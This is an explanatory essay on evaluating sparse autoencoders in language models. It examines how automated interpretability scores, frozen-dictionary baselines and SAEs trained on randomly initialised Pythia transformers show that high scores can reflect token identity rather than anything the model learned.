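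The best evidence for the shallow-model view is that three tokens approximate GPT-2 small's activations well. But the result comes from a small 2019 model, and the approximation predicts the next token badly, so the model must be using information that the approximation omits. The 56% to 72% that Houghton and colleagues attribute to context also counts against the idea that activations contain little more than the current word.

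Bhalla and colleagues found more direct evidence by training probes to identify which of many subjects an exam question came from, based on an SAE's latents. The probes did clearly better with latents from an SAE trained to keep some of its activity steady across neighbouring tokens than with latents from standard SAEs for the same model. The model's activations must therefore have contained information about the subject that the standard SAEs made harder to find.

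However, the training method can't be the whole explanation. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a survey of 3.5 million latents from five models, found that latents for a single word are concentrated in layer 0. If the training method alone produced them, they should be about as common in deeper layers. What the model has done to the token by a given layer evidently matters too. In the invented example, the same token's latent loses half its value when the token's share of the activation falls from 49% to 25%.

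Even a large contribution from context can be shallow. Houghton and colleagues don't break down the 56% to 72%, and some of it could reflect the previous word, the position in the text or the syntax of the sentence. An SAE that captured all of it might still have many latents for things like "the word after a comma".

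## What does an automated interpretability score reward?

A dictionary of 100,000 latents is too large to interpret by hand, so researchers have language models do most of the interpreting. One model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation, such as "the word 'bank'". A second model, the judge, uses only this explanation to predict where the latent fires in other passages. The latent's automated interpretability score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

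A latent for a single word is about the easiest kind to explain and predict, so it can score high. Researchers nevertheless often cite high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model uses.

### From passages to a score

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in 2023. OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and found over 1,000 with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but called most of these neurons not very interesting. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation. A neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help it count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both.

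In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to SAEs. They ran 10 million tokens through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a concise explanation.

In simulation scoring, OpenAI's original method for testing an explanation, a judge uses the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection scoring, the judge reads whole, unmarked passages and decides which of them activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them.

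Fuzzing and detection are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs about $680 by fuzzing, $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So fuzzing seems reasonably good at its intended purpose, measuring whether an explanation describes where a latent fires.

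The tests can be quite small. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, score each latent by the judge's accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the explanation is based on 15 passages of 21 tokens each and the judge classifies another 14, so one mistake lowers a latent's score by about seven percentage points.

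### Trainers and sarcasm

Heap and colleagues report AUROC instead of accuracy. To compute it, one needs the judge's confidence $c$ that the latent fires in each example. Any threshold on $c$ turns these confidences into yes or no answers, with a hit rate (the share of firing examples that get a yes) and a false-alarm rate (the share of the other examples that get a yes). Lowering the threshold raises both rates and traces out a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a random firing example gets a higher confidence than a random non-firing one, with ties counting half:

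$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{+} > c_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{+} = c_{-})$$

If the judge answers only yes or no, with hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, this becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = h(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\right] = \frac{1 + h - f}{2}$$

which is the same as accuracy when the test has equally many firing and non-firing examples.

Heap and colleagues found a latent for the word "trainers" in layer 12 of an untrained Pythia-6.9B. Its three strongest examples are about tennis coaches, simulators for practising tasks, and running shoes, so the latent responds to the word rather than to any one meaning. If it fires on nothing else, a judge given the explanation "the word 'trainers'" would find every firing example and raise no false alarms, so $h = 1$, $f = 0$ and AUROC is 1.

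A latent might instead track sarcasm perfectly. Even with the correct explanation, the judge would find sarcasm hard to recognise in a short passage. If it correctly labels 70% of the sarcastic passages and wrongly flags 30% of the others, AUROC is (1 + 0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.7. We would learn far more about the model from the sarcasm latent, yet it scores much lower, only because of the judge's errors.

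The score therefore rewards predictable firing. It does not measure whether the latent depends on anything the model learned. It also does not measure how abstract the latent is, which Heap and colleagues consider an important omission.

A token latent can still score poorly if its explanation is poor. Llama's explanation for the "trainers" latent mentions people who train others, but also units of measurement and abbreviations for technical standards. A wrong explanation can also score well. One latent from a randomized version of the same model fires on "hand", and three of its five example passages contain the phrase "on the other hand". Its explanation is about body parts and objects held in the hand, but it still scored 0.917, presumably because the judge only had to recognise the word.

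### Easy comparisons

The passages on which the latent doesn't fire are usually a random sample of text, which makes the test easier than it looks. Suppose the explanation of the "river bank" latent from the earlier example is just "the word 'bank'". If "bank" makes up one in 10,000 tokens, 50 random passages of 32 tokens each will contain it a total of 0.16 times on average. Most such samples won't contain it at all, so the judge will almost never make a mistake, even though the explanation doesn't mention rivers.

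Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, and a high score on random passages doesn't distinguish a token latent, which fires on a token in general, from a context latent, which fires on it only in a particular context. A better test would include passages that contain "bank" but don't activate the latent, similar to the near misses that Liu and colleagues used.

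The choice of passages used to write the explanation can also make a token latent look like a concept latent. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of its activations led to an explanation that also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The latent seems to respond mostly to the letters "buff".

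Comparing detection with fuzzing can expose explanations that identify the token but not the context. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires on the verb in phrases such as "this is needed because". Its explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, "is" was marked, so the judge could tell it was a linking verb. But linking verbs are so common in English that the explanation didn't help the judge decide which passages activate the latent.

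Still, a latent can score highly without being a token latent. The finance latent described earlier, for instance, should be easy to detect if the passages mention banks or mortgages. Paulo and colleagues also found that scores in Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers, where we would expect the most single-word latents. Many early latents may respond to groups of tokens that have little in common. For one latent in layer 0, the method's best explanation was a list of nouns for sports, social groups and objects, which scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing.

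A latent with a low score can still matter to the model. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that scored only 0.6 on detection, but activating it made the model write words related to reputation. They then scored explanations of what latents do to the model's output. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure than latents with high ones.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

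If a score shows that training has found meaningful latents, an SAE that can't learn properly should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by setting parts of an SAE to random values and preventing them from changing, or from changing much. They trained the rest as usual, on activations from a normal, trained language model. There are three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every decoder direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
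- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the threshold at which a latent fires and the direction it adds.

Korznikov and colleagues got the idea for the soft-frozen version from watching an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They suspected that SAEs reach good scores by slightly adjusting random directions.

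GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 random latents from each SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A judge then classified 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. Mean accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. These figures come from a single training run, so the 0.02 gap may be noise. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

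They also used two tests from SAEBench. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the property from that latent alone. Chance accuracy is 0.5. Causal editing swaps some of the latent values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

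The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE for Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on every measure in Korznikov and colleagues' paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, but the last two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing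 but only 0.66 on probing.

"Match" also overstates the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, covering two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

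Even so, the gaps are small for SAEs with such severe handicaps. Sparse probing leaves little room for large ones, because Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing individual dimensions of the residual stream, without an SAE. The fully trained SAE scores only 0.07 higher, and the one with the frozen encoder scores slightly lower. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with a property by chance.

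The results for Llama-3-8B look even closer. With BatchTopK, the fully trained SAE scored 0.766 on probing and 0.533 on editing, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.752 and 0.519. However, an edit that changes nothing would average 0.5 on the editing test, with 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. One frozen-decoder SAE of another design, JumpReLU, explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. The editing test barely separates a working SAE from a broken one in this layer, so it provides little evidence about the baselines. The Gemma-2-2B results at layer 19 have the same problem, with all editing scores between 0.49 and 0.52.

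### How much can a frozen dictionary still learn?

One objection is that the soft-frozen directions aren't very frozen. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely, and it accounts for 36% of the squared length. If one of the model's features is perpendicular to $d_0$, the latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

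Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't represent real features, because the chance that any of its starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 1 in $10^{315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match is still possible and might be good enough for these tests.

They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, training controls less than 10% of the squared length. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637. The editing score stayed fairly high even though training could change much less, which weakens the objection for that test. The probing score had little room to fall because it was already close to that of the raw residual stream.

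A more serious objection is that freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn from the activations of a real, trained model. The automated interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder may learn to make a latent fire on mortgages or on French text even if the latent's decoder direction is random. Good scores for such an SAE show that the score measures little about decoder directions, which matters for steering a model with them, but not that random firing patterns are just as easy to explain.

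The frozen encoder tests that directly, and it did much worse. Paulo and colleagues also tried an SAE with entirely random weights on a trained model. Its median latent scored 0.55 on fuzzing, close to the 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations, while latents in a trained SAE had medians around 0.75. So automated interpretability scores can be used to distinguish a trained encoder from a random one.

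Some of the frozen encoder's latents probably score well because activations for the same token resemble each other. A random direction will point more towards some tokens than others, and with a high enough threshold the latent may fire only on those. If these tokens are all forms of one word, or happen to be related, the judge will recognise them easily. Korznikov and colleagues report a few surprisingly abstract explanations from their baselines, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", but they chose these examples from the highest-scoring latents.

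Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluation methods, not SAEs as such. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also treats their results as a reason to examine the benchmarks. Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE with a frozen decoder was markedly worse at controlling how a model identifies the recipient in a sentence such as "John gave a drink to Mary".

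*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a similar result for an SAE's encoder. The tasks were to match corresponding items in fields such as formal mathematics and biomedical vocabulary by comparing their active latents. The trained encoder did significantly better than a random encoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random encoder did worse than the model's raw activations on every task in the main set.

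### A random dictionary or a random model

The frozen baselines differ from SAEs trained on randomized transformers. Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained language model and restrict what the SAE can learn, while Heap and colleagues randomize the language model and train the SAE without that restriction.

Freezing an SAE's dictionary leaves everything the model has learned in the activations. If the latents score well, the score doesn't depend much on the SAE's random part. A soft-frozen latent that fires on legal language may still reflect something the model learned about law, because training could still adjust its encoder to detect it.

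When an SAE is trained on a randomized transformer, it can learn both its encoder and its decoder, but the randomized weights contain no knowledge of law. A latent that scores well there can only reflect the input text, the structure of the network, and the trained model's embeddings if the researchers kept them. A randomized transformer is therefore the better control for the claim that a token latent reflects nothing the model learned.

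## Can an autoencoder trained on an untrained transformer look just as interpretable?

An SAE trained on an untrained transformer can look just as interpretable as one trained on a trained transformer by the usual automated score, at least when the transformer is large. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer with 6.9 billion random parameters, and the latents scored about as well as those from the trained version. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in a much smaller model in 2023, though they concluded from the experiment as a whole that training makes a real difference.

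### The 2023 control

An activation depends on both the text and what the model does with it, so an interesting latent may come from either. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know how much the text alone could explain their latents. They trained their SAEs on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer model. For the control described earlier, they trained another SAE on the same neurons after shuffling the model's weights.

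Apart from the single-token latents, Bricken and colleagues couldn't make much sense of what this SAE had learned. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text alone would produce.

But in their automated scoring, reported in an appendix, the median latent from the shuffled model scored higher than the median latent from the trained one. They used simulation scoring, with Anthropic's Claude 2 as both explainer and judge and 60 snippets of nine tokens for each latent. Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where automated scores separated random and trained models effectively, which is hard to reconcile with those medians.

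The shuffled model had the higher median score because more of its latents were single-token latents, which are trivial to explain. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its highest activation range. The shuffled model's single-token latents were also purer, since they fired on the same token even when they fired weakly. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about the same as polysemantic neurons.

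The test probably added to this advantage. A third of the 60 snippets showed tokens that strongly activate the latent, but outside the contexts where they usually do so. A latent for "span" still fires on "span" in these snippets, which makes its activation easy to predict. But for a latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose, Claude had to recognize from a few words that the text was not mathematical.

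Two other measures favoured the trained model. A blinded human rater scored its latents higher, although the scoring included points for sensible effects on the model's output, which a shuffled model's latents can't get. The second measure tested these effects directly. Claude read a latent's explanation and judged which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 (chance) for the shuffled model. SAE training doesn't use information about what the model does with an activation, so agreement between when a latent fires and how it affects the output has to come from the model. This is good evidence that many of the trained model's latents reflect something it learned, but a median doesn't show whether any particular token latent does.

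### Five versions of each model

A one-layer model leaves open what happens in deep ones, where random layers have more chances to scramble the input. Heap and colleagues tested this in a paper that first appeared in January 2025. They revised it in January 2026, under a more cautious title, for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose starting weights are also public, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

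| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings | Same vector each time a token appears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Step-0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Yes |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Redrawn at random | Redrawn at random | Yes |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Redrawn at random | Trained | Yes |
| Noise control | Trained | Fresh random noise for every token | No |

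To redraw a weight matrix, they sampled each entry from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This preserves the scale of the weights, which changes during training and affects how quickly activations grow from layer to layer. The re-randomized versions therefore differ from the trained model only in how their weights are arranged, while the step-0 version also differs in scale.

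The SAEs used the TopK rule with $k = 32$ and an expansion factor of 64, which gives 262,144 latents for the largest model, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Heap and colleagues trained one SAE at each layer of the smallest models, at every second layer of the one-billion-parameter model and at every fourth layer of the largest. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text dataset. They picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. They summarised the results as AUROC.

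### Scores by model size

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the noise control stays close to chance. Heap and colleagues show these results only in plots, but their appendix lists individual scores for two randomly sampled latents from each SAE for this model. That makes 16 latents per version, and their averages are:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 | All |
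|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

With so few latents, the overall averages for the first four versions have a standard error of about 0.03, so the differences between them are not meaningful. It also seems to make no difference whether the random model keeps the trained embeddings, which place related words near each other.

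In this sample, the trained model's latents score higher than the random ones in early layers and lower in late ones, which the overall averages don't show. This could be chance, but late latents in the trained model may score lower partly because they are harder to describe. For example, one of its latents in layer 28 seems to respond to the company Procter & Gamble, which all five of its example passages mention. Llama's explanation was "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the latent scored 0.71. In the same layer of a re-randomized model, a latent for the ampersand scored a perfect 1.00.

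The random versions' latents often fire on a word regardless of its meaning. One latent in layer 4 fires on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". Another, in layer 20, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Some latents fire on several unrelated words. Llama described one step-0 latent as a mix of nouns and adjectives "such as core, climbing, bot, and filtration". This is closer to a list of words than a concept, but the latent still scored 0.92.

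Heap and colleagues report that scores for the random versions were relatively low in the 70-million-parameter model and moved closer to the trained model's scores as size increased. By 410 million parameters, they say, the scores do not distinguish trained models from random ones. In the three smallest models, scores fell with depth for both versions, but there was no such overall decline at one billion parameters. Detection scoring also produced similar curves for the trained and random versions.

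Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger models score higher because they get larger SAEs, whose latents can be more specific. Their own checks give this little support. On the 160-million-parameter model, results stayed stable when they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128, an eightfold difference in the number of latents. On the one-billion-parameter model, they cut the expansion factor to 2 and $k$ to 4. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but interpretability scores were about the same with 4,096 latents as with 131,072.

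Another possibility is that larger models have longer activation vectors, which leave more room between tokens. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each token many chances of a close neighbour, and the nearest one typically has a similarity of about

$$\frac{4.1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

That is 0.18 in the smallest model (512 dimensions) and 0.06 in the largest. In a random model these neighbours are arbitrary, so a latent that also fires on its token's neighbours is harder to explain. In a trained model the neighbours tend to be related words, so firing on them makes the latent less hard to explain than firing on arbitrary ones. This would account for the random models catching up as size increases, and it fits the stable results at a fixed model size. But nobody has tested it, and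 larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in other ways.

The amount of SAE training doesn't explain the results either. When Heap and colleagues trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models, the pattern stayed the same. With only one million tokens, reconstruction of the one-billion-parameter model got worse and scores fell sharply with depth, so the score is sensitive to severe undertraining.

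### Reconstruction and recovered loss

The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations, as measured by explained variance and by the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. The re-randomized versions came closer to the trained model than step-0 did, most visibly in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this difference, since only the re-randomized versions have weights as large as the trained model's.

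The noise control was often much harder to reconstruct, and a rough calculation shows why. With a dictionary of 262,144 random directions, the 32 that best match a 4,096-dimensional vector of pure noise capture only about 12% of its squared length. If the vector is instead the same every time its token appears, one latent pointing in its direction can capture all of it, and this dictionary has room for five latents per token.

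Reconstruction errors also tended to rise with depth in the noise control, while they fell in the other versions. This is a little surprising, because Heap and colleagues would expect successive layers to make the noise more structured and therefore easier to reconstruct.

One popular measure of reconstruction is useless for random models. Loss recovered compares how well a model predicts text in three conditions: with its normal activations, with the SAE's reconstructions in their place, and with zeros in their place. If $L$ is the prediction loss, where lower is better, the usual formula is

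$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A score of 1 means the reconstructions work as well as the original activations, and 0 means they work no better than replacing the activations with zeros. In the trained Pythia models, the SAEs scored about as well as other SAEs in the literature.

The formula assumes that the original activations help the model predict text, and in a random model they don't. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.82$. Suppose a random model does slightly worse than that, with a loss of 10.90, and that zeros bring it to 10.82 and reconstructions to 10.86. The formula then gives

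$$\frac{10.82 - 10.86}{10.82 - 10.90} = 0.5$$

So the SAE would appear to recover half of the model's performance, even though the model had none. A tiny change in any of the three numbers could change the result to almost any value. Heap and colleagues therefore say that the measure makes sense only for the trained model.

### What the noise control rules out

The noise control changes only the input, giving a word like "taxes" a new random vector each time it appears. The trained layers, the kind of SAE, the explainer and the judge all stay the same, yet scores drop to chance. This shows that the similarity between trained and random models isn't just a result of SAEs scoring around 0.85 on any input.

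The explanations show that Llama had few clear patterns to describe. It described one latent, which scored 0.43, as firing on "function words and nouns that are part of common prepositional phrases or clauses", a category that covers much of English.

High scores therefore require a consistent link between tokens and vectors. The other four versions all have this link, and the random ones have almost no other structure.

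But the control removes more than the identity of the current token. Text enters the model only through the embeddings, so when they are pure noise, the activations contain no information about the current word or earlier ones. No explanation in terms of words could then beat chance, whatever the layers computed. The control confirms that the scoring method gives low scores when it should, but it can't show that the random models' high scores come from token identity rather than some trace of the context. The evidence for token identity is that most of the latents plainly respond to particular tokens.

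Position is one of the few things a model can still track without information about the words. In the noise control, all ten example passages for the two listed latents in layer 28 begin at the start of a text. These latents may well track position, but Llama described them as responding to punctuation and function words, and they scored 0.51 and 0.44.

### How sparse structure survives random weights

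Heap and colleagues propose two possible causes for the high scores. The input may already have the structure that SAEs are designed to find, in which only a few of many features are active at a time, and random layers may preserve it. Alternatively, random layers may strengthen this structure or even create it from input that has none.

Preservation is easy to derive for a single linear step. Suppose that the input to a layer is

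$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, $z$ says how active each feature is and is mostly zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

This has the same form as before, with the dictionary $WD$ in place of $D$. Since $z$ hasn't changed, the same features are active on the same inputs. An SAE trained on $Wx$ could therefore find latents that fire just as the original features do, even though $W$ contains nothing learned. The automated score depends only on when latents fire.

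The argument holds only if $W$ keeps the feature directions distinct. If $W$ mapped two columns of $D$ onto the same line, no SAE could separate them. A large random matrix is unlikely to do this, because it roughly preserves the angles between vectors as long as its output has enough dimensions.

Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, to which the derivation doesn't apply, but recovering the current token doesn't require linearity. At the input, $D$ is the embedding table and $z$ has a single 1, in the current token's place. A feed-forward sublayer takes only the vector at its own position as input. If a transformer had no attention, every "Stark" would therefore have the same vector at any given depth, whatever the sublayers computed, and an SAE with enough latents could assign a latent to each token.

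Attention complicates this by mixing in earlier tokens. In an untrained model it mixes them almost evenly, because small random weights produce similar attention scores for all positions. Attention to 100 earlier tokens then adds roughly the average of their vectors. If those vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, their average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so its squared length is about 1% of the current token's. The vectors for "Stark" in different sentences would still be nearly identical.

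Repetitive text is the exception. If 20 of those 100 tokens are backslashes, their contributions point in the same direction and add up to a length of 0.2, more than twice that of the other 80 tokens combined. This may be why some latents in the shuffled one-layer model fired on stretches of LaTeX and code. A random network could carry this crude information about context without having learned to recognize LaTeX. The estimate is rough because random matrices rescale what attention adds, many layers accumulate it, and weights redrawn at trained scale can make attention much less even.

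### Toy data and word vectors

To see whether random layers do more than preserve structure, Heap and colleagues made artificial data with 512 features represented in 256 dimensions. Each example had five active features on average, and some features were much more common than others. They passed the data through a small random network like a transformer's feed-forward sublayer, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and trained separate SAEs on its inputs and outputs. For comparison, they repeated this with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features.

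On the inputs, they could compare the SAEs with the true features. For each true feature, they measured its similarity to the closest latent's decoder direction, then averaged these similarities over all features. With enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the true features nearly perfectly.

Nobody knows the true features in the outputs, or whether there are any, so the same check isn't possible there. Heap and colleagues instead measured how sparse an SAE's activations could be at a given level of explained variance. They take good reconstruction from a few latents as a sign of sparse structure.

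By this measure, the artificial data was far sparser than noise before it entered the random network, but the difference was small afterwards. The outputs looked fairly sparse whether or not the inputs had sparse features, which suggests that the random network itself contributes to the sparsity.

They repeated the experiment with GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed vector based on counts of the words that occur near it. The gap between real vectors and matching noise was smaller than with the artificial data, so any sparse structure in the word vectors is less pronounced. Passing either the real vectors or the noise through a random network again made them easier to reconstruct sparsely.

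It isn't clear, however, that the second finding has anything to do with features. Random matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, so noise that was spread equally in every direction comes out concentrated in the stretched ones. An SAE can then explain more of the variance with fewer latents by concentrating on those directions. The outputs would look sparser by this measure even if they contained no sparse features.

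The small network also lacks two important parts of a transformer, attention and the skip connection. The skip connection alone would keep a token's embedding in the residual stream even if the random layers preserved nothing. Preservation therefore explains the scores without the second cause, although both may contribute. Heap and colleagues present their experiments as showing only that both causes are plausible.

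Chess provides some indirect evidence for preservation. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better when the transformer was trained than when it was random. In language, a rare word such as "serendipitous" is already a sparse and meaningful unit of the input. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand, so no single input token corresponds to it. If random networks merely pass on their input, SAEs trained on them should recover words well and forks poorly.

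### Is the autoencoder making a mistake?

Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on a random network may still describe the network's computation faithfully. That computation is basic: the network carries its input forward and perhaps sharpens the input's sparse structure. A latent for "Stark" could be part of an accurate description of this process. A less charitable reading of these results is that SAEs find structure where there is none.

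The description is correct, since the network's activations do depend on whether the token is "Stark". But a researcher can't infer from a high score that the model has learned something.

If this defence of SAEs is right and a "Stark" latent accurately describes a random model, then finding one in a trained model shows little more than that the token's identity has reached that layer, which the skip connection makes likely in any transformer. The latent's score doesn't provide evidence of anything beyond this.

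The trained model's token latents may still reflect something learned. The random models show only that such latents can arise without training, and the "P" latent described earlier seems to have stood for several learned features. The output test that Bricken and colleagues used suggests a way to identify latents that reflect learning. A latent's explanation usually helped predict its effect on the next token in the trained model, but was no help in the shuffled model.

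Heap and colleagues regard the usual SAE metrics as useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomized model. A score of 0.85 looks impressive compared with chance, but much less so if the randomized model also gets 0.85.

### One model family and few repeated runs

All of these models belong to the Pythia family. They share a basic design and were trained on similar text, so the five sizes are not independent tests. Other families may differ in ways that matter here, such as vocabulary size or the scale of the weights.

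The samples of latents are also small. In the appendix, scores for individual latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.011. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.016. A true gap of 0.03 between the trained and random models could easily go unnoticed at any one layer.

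Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, but only for the 70-million-parameter model. This was probably because of compute time, since one version of that model took about an hour on a single GPU and one version of the largest took about 70 hours. As a result, the repeated runs cover the model whose random and trained versions differ most, while the closest match, at 6.9 billion parameters, comes from one run per version.

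Even if the trained and re-randomized models had identical average scores, their latents could still differ greatly. In layer 16 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a latent that seems to fire on the house number in European postal addresses, such as the 8 in "Largo Augusto 8, 20122 Milano", scored 0.96. In the same layer of a re-randomized model, a latent that fires on the word "record" scored 0.97.

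## Which measurements do separate trained from untrained transformers?

The address latent and the "record" latent scored almost the same, although the first presumably fires on many different numbers and the second on a single word. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. This measure separates trained from random transformers much better than the automated score does. Other researchers have checked latents against independently known facts, such as where the pieces stand in a chess game, and others have examined how a layer computes one set of latents from another.

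### Token-distribution entropy

To measure the spread, Heap and colleagues take the latent's strongest example passages, the same ones the explainer reads. Let $a(v)$ be the latent's total activation on token $v$ in these passages. The token's share $p(v)$ and the latent's token-distribution entropy $H$ are

$$p(v) = \frac{a(v)}{\sum_u a(u)}, \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

If a latent fires only on "record", that token's share of the activation is 1. Since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the latent's entropy is 0 bits. If a latent fires equally on eight tokens, each has a share of 1/8 and contributes 3/8 of a bit, for a total of 3 bits. If one of the eight accounts for 90% of the activation and the rest is spread evenly over the other seven, the entropy is only about 0.75 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, much like the one Gao and colleagues used for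 their token-selective cluster.

In the trained Pythia models, entropy rises with depth, so latents in later layers tend to respond to a wider range of tokens. In the randomized models, entropy tends to be lower, and the latents don't become more complex with depth. One would expect this if random layers mostly pass the current token along.

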